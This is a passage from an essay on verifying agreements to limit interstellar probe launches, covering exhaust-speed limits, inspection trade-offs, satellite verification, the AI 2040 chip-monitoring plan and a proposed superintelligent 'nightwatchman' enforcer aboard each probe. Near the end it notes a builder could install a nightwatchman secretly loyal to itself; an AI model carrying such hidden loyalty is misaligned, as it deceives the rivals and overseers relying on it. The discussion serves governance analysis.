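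An agreement might do best to limit exhaust speed. An engine with an exhaust speed of 1,000 kilometres a second would be more than good enough for travel between the planets, but it would need about ten trillion tonnes of fuel to bring one tonne to 0.1c, even with none set aside for braking. Armstrong and Sandberg's engine has an exhaust speed of about 25,000 kilometres a second. Telescopes could measure a working engine's exhaust speed from the spectrum of its glow, but inspectors would have to examine engines that nobody had fired yet.

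The probe itself would be the hardest part to find. Inspectors could compare the material entering a factory with what leaves it, but if the factory processed a million tonnes a year, they would need measurements accurate to one part in a million to notice one missing tonne. With an error of 0.1%, a thousand tonnes could disappear unnoticed each year. The parties to an agreement should probably assume that someone can build a replicator in secret, and focus on the means of launching it.

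These checks would also depend on knowing where to look. Inspectors can visit declared sites, but they would need the right to visit undeclared ones at short notice, and any in the Kuiper belt would take years to reach. The checks would also not rule out much smaller probes. A 30-gram probe at 0.1c has less kinetic energy than a one-gigawatt power station produces in four hours, so the parties could not rely on limits designed for a one-tonne craft.

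### When inspections help an attacker

Even a builder that intended to comply might refuse these inspections, because the inspectors' report would list the power stations, repair depots and spare launchers that an attacker would most want to hit. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is so rare mainly because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security.

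As an invented example, suppose rivals want at least a 90% chance of catching a violation, and each inspection has an independent 50% chance of finding one. They would need four inspections. But suppose each inspection also makes a successful attack on the builder 5 percentage points more likely, and the builder will accept an increase of no more than 10 points. The builder will then allow only two inspections, which give the rivals a 75% chance, so the two sides can't agree. If better instruments raised the chance per inspection to 80% without revealing anything more, two inspections would give the rivals a 96% chance, and both sides could accept the agreement.

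Arms control has sometimes achieved this by limiting where inspectors could go. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of missiles, American inspectors were based outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. They could check any vehicle leaving the gate that was large enough to hold a banned missile, without touring the whole plant. Inspectors in space might similarly check every large cargo that leaves a mine. This would work for a 2,400-tonne rocket but would miss a 30-gram replicator.

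Dual-use technology worsens the trade-off more in some cases than in others. Every modern arms control deal has limited something with civilian uses, including rockets, aircraft and ships, so dual use does not by itself make agreement impossible. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that it matters because it changes what information states need and reveal. Inspectors need more access if military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart, and that access reveals more secrets if the technology is closely tied to the rest of the military and the economy.

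By this reasoning, a giant coilgun would be the easiest launcher to control, because it looks like nothing else and has no other use. Laser satellites would be among the hardest, because they resemble ordinary satellites from a distance and the same constellation might carry military messages or run a country's AI systems. Self-replicating factories would be just as hard, since inspectors allowed inside one could learn how to copy it.

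New technology could make an agreement easier or harder to verify. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) recommends asking how a technology affects monitoring from outside, control over what a state reveals, and concealment. Telescopes spread around the Sun would reduce the need for on-site inspections, while factories that can make almost anything would help a cheating state hide its work.

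Rivals must also want an agreement. According to a War on the Rocks article on verifying limits on AI, some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting that it was vulnerable to the other. A race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis for restraint. A race to the stars has the same problem if first arrivals can hold what they settle.

Vaynman argues in a book on arms control that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can lead rivals to make agreements. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings hedge with lightly monitored deals, while those that had expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive verification. But such opportunities may come years apart, while the industry to be limited might double every few months, which favours reaching an agreement before there is much to inspect.

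### Inspection by satellite

In the 1980s the Canadian government studied PAXSAT, a proposal to verify agreements by satellite instead of sending people. PAXSAT A examined whether one satellite could inspect another and tell if it was a weapon, and PAXSAT B looked at monitoring forces on the ground from orbit. The studies concluded that the idea was feasible with the technology of the time, but Canada never built the system. The satellites would have served the members of a treaty, so that countries without spy satellites did not have to rely on the superpowers' word.

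Satellites are expensive to launch, so designers leave out whatever the mission does not need. PAXSAT A relied on this to infer much about a satellite's purpose from the size of its optics, solar panels, radiators and fuel tanks. An inspection craft with a 30-centimetre telescope could see details about 20 centimetres across from 100 kilometres away, enough to measure all of these parts. It might also detect heat from a high-power laser during a test.

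The principle would be less reliable after an industrial explosion. If material in space were easy to obtain, a builder could add false panels, hide a large mirror inside a shell or make every satellite far bigger than its job required. A fleet of inspection craft would also worry the builder, because a spacecraft that can fly close to a satellite can probably damage it. The parties might have to agree on minimum distances and let each other examine the inspection craft.

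### Monitored growth in *AI 2040*

The most detailed recent plan for joint monitoring concerns AI. *AI 2040*, a scenario by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, describes the United States and China agreeing to slow AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the two countries would check on each other without having to trust each other. They would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them to data centres that each side could audit. The forecasters estimate that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. They think a secret project with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage, so the agreement could survive some cheating.

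The same 1.5% might be enough to defeat an agreement on launches. In an industry with 29 terawatts of useful power, enough for the thousand-probe fleet, 1.5% is about 435 gigawatts. A launcher using that much power at 50% efficiency could bring a one-tonne probe to 0.1c in three and a half weeks.

Another part of the plan seems more useful for space. It confines AI-driven economic growth to zones that all parties monitor, partly because small differences in growth rates compound quickly. If two countries started with equal economies, and one grew by 150% a year and the other by 100%, the first economy would be about nine times as large as the second after ten years. If the parties allowed self-replicating industry only in a few agreed regions of space, they would no longer have to work out what every mine was for. Unexplained heat anywhere else would be a violation. The parties could check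 for it with telescopes fairly well near the Earth's orbit, but poorly in the Kuiper belt.

The scenario also has a supplement on space governance, which covers how to divide the stars among people. *Introducing Plan A* mentions auctions for galaxies and says the forecasters left this material out of the main text because they worried it would put off policymakers in Washington. According to a critical essay, *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality*, one idea is to distribute 10% of the resources now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. The supplement also suggests a waiting period before people could sell their shares.

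The essay objects that today's rich would still buy up most of the stars, and suggests shares that nobody could sell. It also proposes allocating the first 1,000 light years now and deciding on each shell beyond that later. No probe could cross the first shell in under a thousand years, so there would be plenty of time to decide. Both schemes would make an early launch less attractive if people expected the later rounds to happen. But someone would have to stop the first settlers from taking the rest in the meantime, and Earth would be too far away to do it.

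### An enforcer on every probe

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops a solution suggested briefly in the supplement. It proposes requiring every probe leaving the solar system to carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that would enforce a short list of rules at the destination. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only protects people and property and enforces contracts.

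The nightwatchman would keep a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else in the new settlement. It would let further probes leave only if they carried a copy of it and obeyed rules against wasteful racing. It would also prevent its settlement from seizing others' property, destroying the universe (if physics allows that) or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. People in different star systems could ask their nightwatchmen to enforce contracts between them.

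The enforcer has to travel with the probe because a distant government would react too late. Sending a report from Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, and receiving a reply would take almost nine years. Forethought cites a suggestion that historical empires could hold together with communication delays of up to about three months.

The proposal would help more with governing other star systems than with managing the rivalry at home. The parties would still have to detect and stop any probe that left without a nightwatchman. Forethought accepts that slow probes, and those without self-replicating technology, would be harmless, but notes that nobody knows where the threshold for danger lies. A nightwatchman sent after a rogue probe might arrive too late or be overpowered. The parties might also have to delay all launches while they agreed on the rules, and they would first need a way to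 verify that delay.

Rivals would also have to inspect the nightwatchman aboard the probe. The builder could install a version secretly loyal to the builder, or replace an approved one just before launch. Inspectors would need to examine its hardware and software, seal them, and watch the probe until it left. Rivals who could do all this would already have most of the access they needed to verify a ban on launches.

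The first drawback listed in the proposal is lock-in. If the rules were too broad or too hard to change, they could stop moral and social progress for a very long time. If they were too narrow or too easy to change, a hostile actor could get around them or rewrite them. Forethought wants people to settle the final version only after careful reflection, which is hard to do during a race that might end within months.

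If all the nightwatchmen were identical, one bug could also affect every settlement at once. Using different designs reduces that danger but makes it more likely that at least one is flawed. For example, if each design had an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw, the chance of at least one flawed design would rise from 1% with a single design to 63% with 100. One settlement with a flawed nightwatchman might be enough to start a new race or destroy everything else.

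A nightwatchman might also have to monitor every large industrial site in its star system, which some people would see as a loss of freedom or privacy that made the future worse. Forethought suggests limiting enforcement to the gravest harms and switching the nightwatchmen off once galaxies are too far apart to affect each other. It would not trust any present government with such power, and would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the AI could enforce only the agreed rules. A rival would need those guarantees before it allowed the first probe to launch, and nobody can give them today.
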